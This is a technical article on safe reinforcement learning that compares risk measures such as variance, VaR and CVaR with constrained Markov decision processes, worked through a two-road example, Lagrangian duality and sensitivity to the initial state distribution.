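# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning: risk as a constraint, risk in the objective, and local optima

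## Background: returns, risk and limits in sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do serious damage, such as a robot that can break itself or a trading program that can bankrupt its owner. A designer can make such an agent cautious in two broad ways. The first, called risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, is to change the quantity that the agent maximises so that risky behaviour scores worse. The second, usually modelled as a constrained Markov decision process, is to leave that quantity alone and impose a limit, for example on total damage or on the probability of a crash. Both use the same few definitions, some from control theory and some from finance.

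### Decision processes, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write an MDP as a tuple of the states, the actions, the transition function and the reward function. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

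The return of one run is the discounted total of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. G is a random quantity: two runs of one policy can differ, because the policy may randomise and because the system may respond differently to the same action. Usage varies on this point. García and Fernández define the return as the expected total, while *R2L* (2025), a paper on policies with reliable returns, treats it as a random variable with a distribution of its own. The second usage suits the study of risk better, since risk is a matter of how G is spread out.

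The ordinary objective is to find the policy with the highest mean return, max E[G] over all policies π. García and Fernández call this the risk-neutral criterion because it doesn't depend on the variance or higher moments of the return distribution. A major advantage of the mean is that an algorithm can compute it one step at a time, because the expected return from a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. Several measures of risk lack such a well-behaved recursion.

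When the transition probabilities are unknown, or there are too many states to list, the agent can improve its policy from samples. In a policy gradient method, the policy is a smooth function of a vector of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent runs the current policy, estimates the gradient of the mean return J(θ), the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest, and takes a small step in that direction: θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where η is the step size. One common estimate multiplies the return of each run by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, so that actions that preceded high returns become more probable. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) reviews methods of this type for problems with risk. Actor-critic methods, a popular subclass of policy gradient methods, add a second component, the critic, which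 learns to predict returns. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy but introduces some bias.

### A short road and a long road

A very small MDP can show most of the difficulties. An agent chooses once between two roads. The short road gives a reward of 10, but on one trip in ten an accident causes 50 units of damage. The long road gives a reward of 6 and is always safe. Damage is counted separately from reward. Since there is only one step, discounting has no effect, and a policy is just a number p, the probability of taking the short road.

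The mean reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. Accidents happen only on the short road, which the agent takes with probability p, and 10% of trips on it end in one. The probability of an accident is therefore 0.1p, and the mean damage is 0.1p × 50 = 5p. The mean reward has slope 4 at every p, so a policy gradient method that follows reward alone increases p until it reaches 1.

A policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 amounts to tossing a weighted coin before the trip. These figures apply before the toss. If the result is the short road, the accident probability is then 10%, regardless of p.

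Tracking reward and damage separately leaves open how much reward would make up for one unit of damage. If one unit of reward offsets one unit of damage, the mean reward minus the mean damage is 6 + 4p − 5p = 6 − p, so the long road is better. A designer who finds any such exchange rate arbitrary may prefer to set a limit on damage and have the agent maximize reward within it.

### What the mean leaves out

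At p = 1 the mean damage is 5, but 90% of trips do no damage and 10% do 50. A certainty of 5 damage, a 10% chance of 50 and a 0.1% chance of 5,000 all have the same mean, so an agent that considers only the mean has no reason to prefer one to another.

García and Fernández reproduce an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, in which the risk-neutral criterion selects the wrong one of two policies. It selects the first because that policy's mean return is 311 + 2γ, compared with 310 + 2γ for the second. But the first policy's return can be as low as 44 + 2γ, whereas the second's never falls below 310 + 2γ. The risk-neutral agent therefore risks a return 266 lower than the second policy's minimum to raise its mean return by one.

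Whether that is foolish depends on how often the agent will face the choice. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, accepts that expectations suit long-running operations in which good and bad luck can average out. He thinks it close to absurd to rely on them for the safety of a building or the avoidance of bankruptcy, where one failure may be the last. A delivery company with ten thousand trips a day could reasonably budget for the mean damage of the short road, but this would not be reasonable for someone who makes the trip once in a car they cannot replace.

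### Variance, value at risk and CVaR

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number for how bad it is. In the definitions below, X is a loss, such as the damage on the road, so larger values are worse.

Variance is the oldest of these measures:

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])².

The variance of the damage at p = 1 is 250 − 25 = 225. A 10% chance of a *bonus* of 50 has the same variance, which illustrates one of the objections that García and Fernández collect, that variance penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. They add that it can understate rare, very large losses. The effect of a variance penalty also depends on whether the designer measures damage or reward. The short road gives a reward of exactly 10 every time, so the variance of the reward is 16p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1 and highest at p = 0.5. A penalty on that variance would penalise a driver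 who mixes the two roads but not one who always takes the dangerous one.

In longer problems, one must also choose whether to measure the variance of the total or of the individual steps. Prashanth and Fu compare a stream of costs 0, 0, 0, 0, … with the stream 100, −100, 100, −100, …. Both streams have a long-run average of zero, and the variance of that average is also zero, so only a per-step variance distinguishes them. They also report that finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. People still use variance because in some industries spread is what matters. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), manufacturers and process engineers still prefer it for its direct link to process variability.

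Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile of the loss. At confidence level α,

VaR_α(X) = min{ z : P(X ≤ z) ≥ α },

the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α. On the road P(X ≤ 0) = 1 − 0.1p, which is at least 0.95 as long as p ≤ 0.5. The 95% VaR of damage is therefore 0 up to p = 0.5, and it jumps to 50 beyond.

A chance constraint is a limit on the probability of a bad event. One common form is

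P(X ≤ d) ≥ α,

where d is the largest tolerable loss. As Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out, this is the same requirement as a limit on value at risk: the inequality holds exactly when VaR_α(X) ≤ d. "An accident on at most 5% of trips" is a chance constraint with d = 0 and α = 0.95, and it permits every p up to 0.5. García and Fernández describe a constraint that looks almost identical, in which the mean return must exceed a threshold with high probability. There the mean itself is uncertain, because the designer does not know the model exactly, so that constraint does not limit how often single runs go badly.

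Neither VaR nor a chance constraint depends on how large the losses are past the threshold. If an accident did 5,000 in damage instead of 50, the accident probability would not change, and neither would the VaR at any p up to 0.5. Rockafellar objects that the confidence level of a chance constraint does not by itself show whether a violation means inconvenience or disaster. Sarykalin and colleagues are less critical, because data on extreme losses are often poor and a measure that does not use them gives steadier estimates.

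Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases, for α = 0.95 the worst 5%. Some care is necessary when losses come in lumps, as they do on the road, because the boundary of the worst 5% may fall in the middle of a lump. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, show that CVaR is then a weighted average,

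CVaR_α(X) = λ · VaR_α(X) + (1 − λ) · E[X | X > VaR_α(X)],

with λ = [P(X ≤ VaR_α(X)) − α] / (1 − α). If VaR is already the largest possible loss, CVaR equals VaR.

For p up to 0.5, the VaR of damage is 0 and the average loss above it is 50. The weight on the VaR is λ = (1 − 0.1p − 0.95) / 0.05 = 1 − 2p, so the CVaR is 2p × 50 = 100p. For example, when p = 0.2, accidents happen on 2% of trips and make up two fifths of the worst 5%. The other three fifths are trips without damage, so the average is 0.4 × 50 = 20. When p is above 0.5, accidents make up all of the worst 5% and the CVaR is 50.

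A common shortcut, which Prashanth and Fu use as their definition, defines CVaR as E[X | X > VaR_α(X)]. This is correct for continuous losses but wrong for the road example at p = 0.2, where it gives 50 instead of the true value, 20. Replacing ">" with "≥" is also wrong here, because it gives 1, the mean damage over all trips.

CVaR owes much of its popularity to a formula from an earlier paper by the same pair, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

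CVaR_α(X) = min over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

One can read c as a reserve set aside against losses. The first term is the reserve itself, and the second is the expected loss beyond it multiplied by 1/(1 − α), which is 20 at the 95% level. A small increase in c raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(X > c)/(1 − α) times that amount. These changes cancel when P(X > c) = 1 − α, which happens at c = VaR, so the minimisation also gives VaR, which does not have to be computed first. In the road example, for c between 0 and 50, the expression in braces is c + 20 × 0.1p × (50 − c) = 100p + (1 − 2p)c. Below p = 0.5 it rises with c, so the best reserve is 0 and the minimum is 100p. Above p = 0.5 it falls, so the best reserve is 50 and the minimum is 50.

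When samples replace a known distribution, the expectation becomes a plain average, and portfolio problems reduce to linear programmes, which standard software can solve at very large scale. Not all of this carries over to reinforcement learning. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) assume that the decision does not affect the probabilities of the random events, and they call this assumption essential for their main results on convexity, the property that guarantees that a local minimum is also a global one. An investor's purchases have little or no effect on the odds in the market, but a policy changes the odds of what the agent meets. In the road example, CVaR as a function of p rises in a straight line and then goes flat, so it is concave rather than convex.

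| Probability of the short road, p | Mean reward, 6 + 4p | Mean damage, 5p | Accident probability, 0.1p | VaR of damage (95%) | CVaR of damage (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 1 | 2% | 0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 2 | 4% | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 5% | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10% | 50 | 50 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 1, accidents become twice as frequent, but CVaR stays the same. Any policy would therefore satisfy a CVaR limit of 50 or more.

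VaR has another defect: the VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose the agent makes two independent trips at p = 0.4. Each trip alone has a VaR of 0. The probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the two trips together is 50. Their combined CVaR is 51.6, well below the sum of their separate CVaRs, 40 + 40 = 80. Prashanth and Fu call a risk measure coherent if the rating of a combination never exceeds the sum of the ratings of its parts and the measure also meets three milder conditions: a loss that is never smaller than another gets a rating at least as high, doubling every loss doubles the rating, and adding a fixed loss raises the rating by exactly that amount. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not because it fails the first condition.

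Sign conventions for CVaR differ between papers. Authors in finance mostly measure losses and average the upper tail. Authors in reinforcement learning often start from the return, where low values are bad. *R2L* defines CVaR as the average of the lowest share τ of returns, and the goal is to maximize it. Its τ of 0.05 corresponds to an α of 0.95.

### Where constraints belong: two usages

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into two branches. Methods in the first keep the optimisation criterion but change how the agent explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a risk metric that guides the choice of actions. Methods in the second change the criterion itself, and the survey divides them into four kinds.

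- The worst-case criterion selects the policy whose worst outcome is best. "Worst" may range over the luck of a single run, or over a set of transition models that the designer considers possible. It picks the second policy in Heger's example. On the road every p above 0 has a worst-case damage of 50, so an agent that minimises worst-case damage takes the long road however rare accidents are. García and Fernández judge the criterion too restrictive in general, and they cite tests in a simulated cliff world in which a worst-case learner was so pessimistic that the caution did more harm than good.
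- The risk-sensitive criterion contains a parameter β that sets how much risk counts. Some versions pass the return through an exponential utility function. Others maximise E[G] − βω, where ω may be the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state.
- The constrained criterion maximises E[G] subject to conditions of the form hᵢ ≤ αᵢ. The hᵢ need not be means. One condition in the survey caps the variance of the return. Another requires that the agent can, with a set probability, always get back to where it started, which a helicopter cannot do after a crash.
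- The remaining criteria come mostly from financial engineering and include VaR and the Sharpe ratio, which divides mean return by its standard deviation. In one portfolio experiment that the survey reports, an agent that optimised the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the asset that carried a risk of default, and the experimenters themselves advised against the measure.

García and Fernández acknowledge that the constrained criterion's place in this list is debatable. They write that it might belong in the other branch, "since the optimization criterion remains", but decide that adding constraints transforms the criterion enough to include it here. They reason that constraints shrink the set of all policies Π to a set of allowable policies Γ, and that the best policy in Γ solves a different problem from the best policy in Π. They are using "criterion" broadly, to mean the whole optimisation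 problem, including its constraints.

In a narrower usage, "objective" means only the quantity that the agent maximises, and limits are separate. Prashanth and Fu use the word this way when they say that a risk measure can enter a problem either as the objective or as a constraint. This usage is useful because it separates the choice of risk measure from the choice of where to put it. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) puts the measure in the objective and maximises ρ(Z), where Z is the random return and ρ may be CVaR or a related measure. A designer could instead maximise the mean reward and require the CVaR of damage to be at most 20, which on the road allows p up to 0.2. From here on, "objective" has the narrow sense.

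Rockafellar holds that there should be no conceptual difference between the treatment of objectives and constraints. Instead of minimising a cost directly, one can introduce an extra variable, require the cost to stay below it, and minimise the variable, which puts all the uncertainty in the constraints. A poor measure of risk is therefore no better as a constraint than as an objective. The two can still differ in how easy they are to specify. To put variance in the objective, a designer must choose β, a rate of exchange between return and variance that few people have an intuition for. To limit variance, the designer must choose a threshold, which Prashanth and Fu argue is more intuitive in many applications. Their example is a traffic controller who asks for 99% confidence that a delay will last less than an hour.

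More recent writing on safety emphasizes limits more. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole subfield by its concern with safety constraints during learning and deployment. It bases its account on the constrained MDP, which was one of four criteria in the survey from ten years earlier.

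## The case for a limit: the constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost signals in addition to the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each cost. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman, whose book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) first came out in 1999 and covers most of the theory below. With a single cost c and a limit d, the problem is to find the policy π that will

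maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Each further cost adds one more inequality. The expectations average over the randomness in the policy, the system and the starting state, which is drawn from an initial distribution μ. A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The agent may use any feasible policy, including one that randomises or bases its actions on the whole history of the run.

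Suppose the designer of the road agent allows a mean damage of 2 per trip. The agent then maximises 6 + 4p subject to 5p ≤ 2. The mean reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy is p = 0.4, which has a mean reward of 7.6 and leads to an accident on 4% of trips.

### Why state a limit and not a price

A limit is useful when the designer already knows what is tolerable. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a wireless transmitter that should deliver data with minimal delay. Higher power makes each transmission more likely to succeed, so an agent that minimised delay alone would always transmit at full power. They instead minimise delay subject to limits on average and peak power. An engineer can often find these limits, in watts, from the battery or a data sheet, whereas penalising power in the objective would require deciding how many milliseconds of delay one watt is worth. Szepesvári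 (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suspects that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. One of his examples is a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the argument in detail for deep learning in general. They criticise the common practice of adding each requirement to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. They argue that such a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units. A limit, by contrast, has the same units as the quantity it limits. They also argue that a coefficient that works on one task may fail on the next.

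In the road example, suppose the rewards are counted in dimes instead of dollars, which multiplies them by ten, to 100 and 60. The limit 5p ≤ 2 does not change, and the best policy is still p = 0.4. But with a penalty of 1 per unit of damage, the agent switches from always taking the long road to always taking the short one, because the short road now earns 40 more and its penalty is still only 5.

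Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty coefficients that make a penalised problem resemble the constrained one also depend on the transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning usually assumes are unknown. In the road example, if the accident rate fell to one in twenty, the mean damage of a short trip would halve to 2.5. An agent with a penalty coefficient of 1 would then switch from always taking the long road to always taking the short one, and its mean damage of 2.5 would exceed the limit of 2. An agent constrained by the limit would raise p to 0.8, which would keep its mean damage at 2.

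Ramirez and colleagues also report how much work it takes to find a good coefficient. In one experiment, a replication of earlier work, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to equal zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, and the closest gave a feasible classifier with 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid and reached 84% accuracy. These are small supervised-learning tasks, so they are weak evidence of how hard tuning is in reinforcement learning, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a coefficient that works.

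Their third argument is about accountability. An auditor can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change the problem statement. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning.

Limits aren't always appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more natural for a preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, where a limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. Under its limit, the road agent may not cause a mean damage of 2.01, but it gains nothing by reducing the mean from 2 to 1. If damage is interchangeable with reward, for instance because an insurer pays for it at a known rate, such a limit makes little sense, and the agent would have been right to switch to the short road when accidents became rarer.

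### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Most of the theory of CMDPs rests on a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by its action probabilities, one describes it by how often it uses each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. One can also picture a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, in which case ν(s, a) is the probability that the last step was action a in state s.

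The expected return at step t is the sum of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. Discounting these terms and adding them up over time gives

(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a),

and in the same way (1 − γ) C(π) = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a), where both sums run over all pairs (s, a). Reward and cost are therefore linear in ν. They are generally not linear in the action probabilities. If a reward lies behind two successive choices, which the agent makes correctly with probabilities p and q, its mean return contains the product pq.

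Not every list of shares is possible, since an agent can only act in a state that it has reached. For every state s, the shares must satisfy

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the share of time in s. On the right, the first term counts runs that start in s and the second counts arrivals from other states or from s itself. Any non-negative ν that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The CMDP is therefore equivalent to a linear programme:

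maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d,

the equation above for every state s, and ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The factor 1 − γ beside d is easy to overlook. Kushwaha and colleagues include this normalising factor in their definition of ν but omit it from the limit. With γ = 0.99, their version of the programme would permit 100 times the intended cost.

The road problem has one state and one step, so γ can be zero. The occupancy measure consists of two numbers, x for the short road and y for the long one. The programme is to maximise 10x + 6y subject to 5x ≤ 2, x + y = 1 and x, y ≥ 0. Its solution is x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, with a value of 7.6.

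A standard solver can handle such programmes for moderate numbers of states and actions if the transition probabilities are known. It returns the best policy overall, not just a local optimum. In theory, the method extends beyond finite problems. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* covers countably many states and actions, where the programme has infinitely many variables and must be approximated by finite programmes. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* covers undiscounted total costs.

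### Why a memoryless policy is enough

A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, by the same rule at every step, though it may randomise. In a CMDP some stationary policy is always among the best, provided that a feasible policy exists. The proof, which Szepesvári sets out following Altman, starts from an arbitrary policy π, however complicated its use of history, and builds a stationary policy π′ with the same occupancy measure:

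π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s), where ν(s) = Σₐ ν(s, a).

In states that π never visits, π′ can do anything. By construction, ν(s, a) = ν(s) π′(a | s). Substituting this into the equations for the shares of time gives a system of linear equations for ν(s) in which π′ is the only policy that appears. The occupancy measure of π′ satisfies the same system. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution, so the two measures are equal. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and expected costs.

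Suppose the agent makes the road trip every day, with γ = 0.9. One policy takes the short road on the first day and the long road after that. Its discounted share of short trips is 1 − γ = 0.1. A stationary policy that takes the short road with probability 0.1 every day has the same share, so it has the same expected discounted reward and damage. But the agent can have at most one accident under the first policy and several under the stationary one. The theorem preserves only means, so memory can matter for limits on tails or probabilities, which a later section covers.

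### Why the best policy usually randomises

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP often does not. In the road example, the damage limit of 2 falls between the mean damages of the two deterministic policies, 0 and 5. An agent that may not randomise has to take the long road and earns 6, which is 1.6 less than it would earn from the mixture that uses the full damage allowance. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomisation with problems that have several constraints, but in this example the optimal policy is random with only one.

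Linear programming also shows how much randomisation is necessary. If a linear programme of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints, excluding the requirements that variables be non-negative. With |S| states and n cost limits, there are |S| + n such constraints. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most n for additional actions. The agent therefore has to randomise in at most n states. For example, a robot with ten thousand states and one damage limit may need to randomise in only one of them. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves a similar bound for countably many states, where some optimal stationary policy uses at most n more actions than a deterministic one.

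Szepesvári notes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation in many applications. If chance decides what each customer sees on a website, or what a self-driving car does, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the outcome. Ruling out randomisation can reduce the achievable reward, and it also makes the problem computationally harder. Even deciding whether a CMDP has a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

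Szepesvári's proof turns the hard problem of whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once into a CMDP. The junctions are the states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting junction. A deterministic policy that comes back there every m steps has a return of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), where N is the number of junctions. A deterministic policy meets both only if it comes back after exactly N steps, and so visits every junction once. An efficient test for whether such a policy exists would therefore solve the original problem efficiently.

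Practical methods still exist. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* finds the best deterministic policy by mixed integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an efficient approximation algorithm for a broad class of limits on both expectations and probabilities. The algorithm is exact on one of the two criteria, value and constraint, and off by at most a chosen ε on the other. McMahan also proves that no efficient algorithm can do better unless P = NP.

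### The Lagrangian and the tie at 0.8

The standard way to bring a limit into a method designed for ordinary MDPs is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ), and describes it as equivalent to the CMDP. This is correct as long as the minimisation comes second, separately for each policy. For a policy that exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so larger and larger prices push L down without bound. For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so the lowest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. An agent that maximises this worst case picks the best feasible policy.

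If one fixes λ, on the other hand, the limit only adds the constant λd, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. Any standard algorithm can solve that, so it is tempting to look for the right price and then forget about the limit. On the road,

L = 6 + 4p − λ(5p − 2) = 6 + 2λ + (4 − 5λ)p.

If λ is below 0.8, L rises with p, so p = 1 maximizes L, with a mean damage of 5. If λ is above 0.8, L falls with p, so p = 0 maximizes L, with a mean reward of only 6. At λ = 0.8 the term in p vanishes, and L is 7.6 for every policy. The right policy, p = 0.4, then ties with all the others, so no fixed λ makes it the only policy that maximizes L.

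The value λ = 0.8 still measures how much the mean reward rises for each extra unit of permitted damage. If the designer raised the limit from 2 to 3, p would rise to 0.6 and the mean reward would rise from 7.6 to 8.4. For a fixed λ, the highest value of L is 10 − 3λ up to λ = 0.8 and 6 + 2λ beyond it. The minimum of this value over λ is 7.6, which is also the mean reward of the best feasible policy. The difference between the two, called the duality gap, is therefore zero. In a paper on the Lagrangian approach, Altman proves that the linear programme and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions.

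Finding the best multiplier λ does not guarantee finding the right policy, and Szepesvári calls the inference from one to the other seriously flawed. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum, so a solver given the reward r − λc at the best λ may return a deterministic policy, even when every deterministic policy is infeasible or wasteful. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability one third, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does, but Bob can change his strategy and beat her unless she does the same. In a CMDP, λ corresponds to Bob's strategy. The right policy must be a best response to λ, and λ must also minimise the Lagrangian for that policy. In the road example only p = 0.4 meets both conditions, because the minimising λ drops to zero at any lower p and grows without bound at any higher p.

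*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that training on r − λc while updating λ is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data, because CMDPs have no duality gap. But the absence of a gap only establishes that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. In the road example, the two values are equal, yet every policy scores the same on r − λc at the optimal λ, so maximizing r − λc does not identify the optimal policy. Whether updating λ still leads to that policy depends on the algorithm, which later sections cover.

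Ties of this kind also occur in problems with more than one step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring agent with three locations. From the base, R₀, it can move to R₁ or R₂, and from either it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and a third at R₂, and as much of the remaining time as possible at base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two moves with a fair coin toss at every step, since it then spends a third of its time in each location.

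Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with a reward of 1 per step at base, w₁ at R₁ and w₂ at R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent's best policy is to return to base every second step, which leaves too little time for the other two locations. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy is to go to that location and stay there. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can.

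### Dependence on where runs begin

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. A CMDP generally has no such policy, because the limit applies to an average over all starting states, so safe starting states can offset dangerous ones.

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. From the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second signal. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both signals. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the mean of the second signal must be at least 0. Let b be the probability that the run starts left and p the probability that the agent stays there. The mean reward is

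b(1 − p) + (1 − b) = 1 − bp,

and the constraint is

−b(1 − p) + (1 − b) ≥ 0, or p ≥ (2b − 1)/b.

The reward falls as p rises, so the agent should stay left as rarely as the constraint permits. When b is at most 0.5, it never has to stay. When b is above 0.5, the best probability of staying is (2b − 1)/b. For b = 0.8, this is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The 20% of runs that start right contribute +0.2 to the second signal. In the 80% that start left, the agent moves right a quarter of the time, which cancels that 0.2.

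| Probability of starting left, b | Best probability of staying left | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of an error in b depends on its direction. A policy tuned to b = 0.6 violates the constraint if the true value is 0.8, because the mean of the second signal is then −0.33. A policy tuned to b = 0.8 still satisfies the constraint if the true value is 0.6, but its mean reward is 0.55 when a mean reward of 0.8 was possible.

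The road agent would have the same problem if its choices varied from day to day. Suppose snow closes the short road on half of all days. The mean damage over all days is then 2.5p, so a limit of 2 allows p = 0.8 on days when the road is open. Someone who sets out on an open day faces an accident probability of 8% instead of 4%, although the road is no safer than before.

This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most MDP algorithms rely. Under this principle, whatever state an optimal policy reaches, the rest of the policy is optimal for the problem that starts there. In Szepesvári's example, if the problem always starts in the left state, only p = 1 is allowed, but the best policy for b = 0.8 moves right a quarter of the time. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates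 the principle, and that limits on the frequencies within each run avoid this problem.

The initial distribution is part of the problem, so the best policy depends on it even if one solves the linear programme exactly. Gradient methods are also sensitive to the policy with which training begins. This starting policy can change which policy the method finds, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A separate section covers this sensitivity.

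Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study how much the best achievable value changes with the initial distribution. Solving the linear programme again for every new distribution can take too long, so they derive upper bounds from an existing solution. The most accurate bound comes from the dual programme, whose solution consists of a multiplier λ for each limit and a value W(s) for each state. The initial distribution appears only in the dual's objective, not its constraints, so an old solution remains feasible under a new distribution. Because the dual is a minimisation, any feasible solution gives an upper bound. In Szepesvári's example with b = 0.8, the solution is λ = 1, W(left) = 0 and W(right) = 2, which gives the bound 2(1 − b) for any other b. This bound is exact for b of 0.5 or more, but at b = 0.3 it gives 1.4,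 when the true optimum is 1.

On 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each, the median error of this bound was at most 0.3% of the true value, even for initial distributions far from the original one. A second bound, from perturbation theory, had median errors of 2% to 9%. A third, based on the concavity of the optimal value, had errors of 9% to 61% and requires solving the problem once for every starting state. Random problems may be easier to bound than real ones, but the first bound was even tighter on a pendulum task with 2,500 states.

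The pendulum also shows how a tuned policy fails. It pivots at the surface of a pool, and the agent should hold it upright while limiting its time under water and the energy used. Tercan and Ozay computed a separate best policy for starts near the top, starts near the bottom and uniformly distributed starts. They then drew 100 random initial distributions and counted how often each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible value. The policy for uniform starts succeeded for 51% of them, the one for starts near the top for 33% and the one for starts near the bottom for 1%.

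The two lower figures have different causes. A pendulum that starts near the top needs very little force, so a policy tuned to such starts can use a lot of force in the states it rarely visits and still stay within its energy limit. Under most other initial distributions those states are common, and the policy exceeds the limit. The policy for starts near the bottom uses energy more sparingly and stays within the limits under many more initial distributions, but it earns slightly too little reward to pass the test. A margin of 0.01 is strict when the penalty for a single step can exceed 16, and the 33% is the more worrying result for safety.

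Tercan and Ozay mention one remedy, a policy that depends on the state where the run started. Such a policy can be robust to every initial distribution, but finding it means solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are many. The policy can also reduce the reward. In Szepesvári's example, the agent would always have to stay left, and at b = 0.8 the mean reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

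## The case for putting risk in the objective

A risk constraint divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones, and the agent then chooses the permitted policy with the highest reward. Critics of constraints argue that if the designer can compare any two distributions of outcomes, and does so consistently, a single scale can represent those preferences. In their view, the agent should maximise that scale, and its shape should reflect how cautious the designer wants the agent to be.

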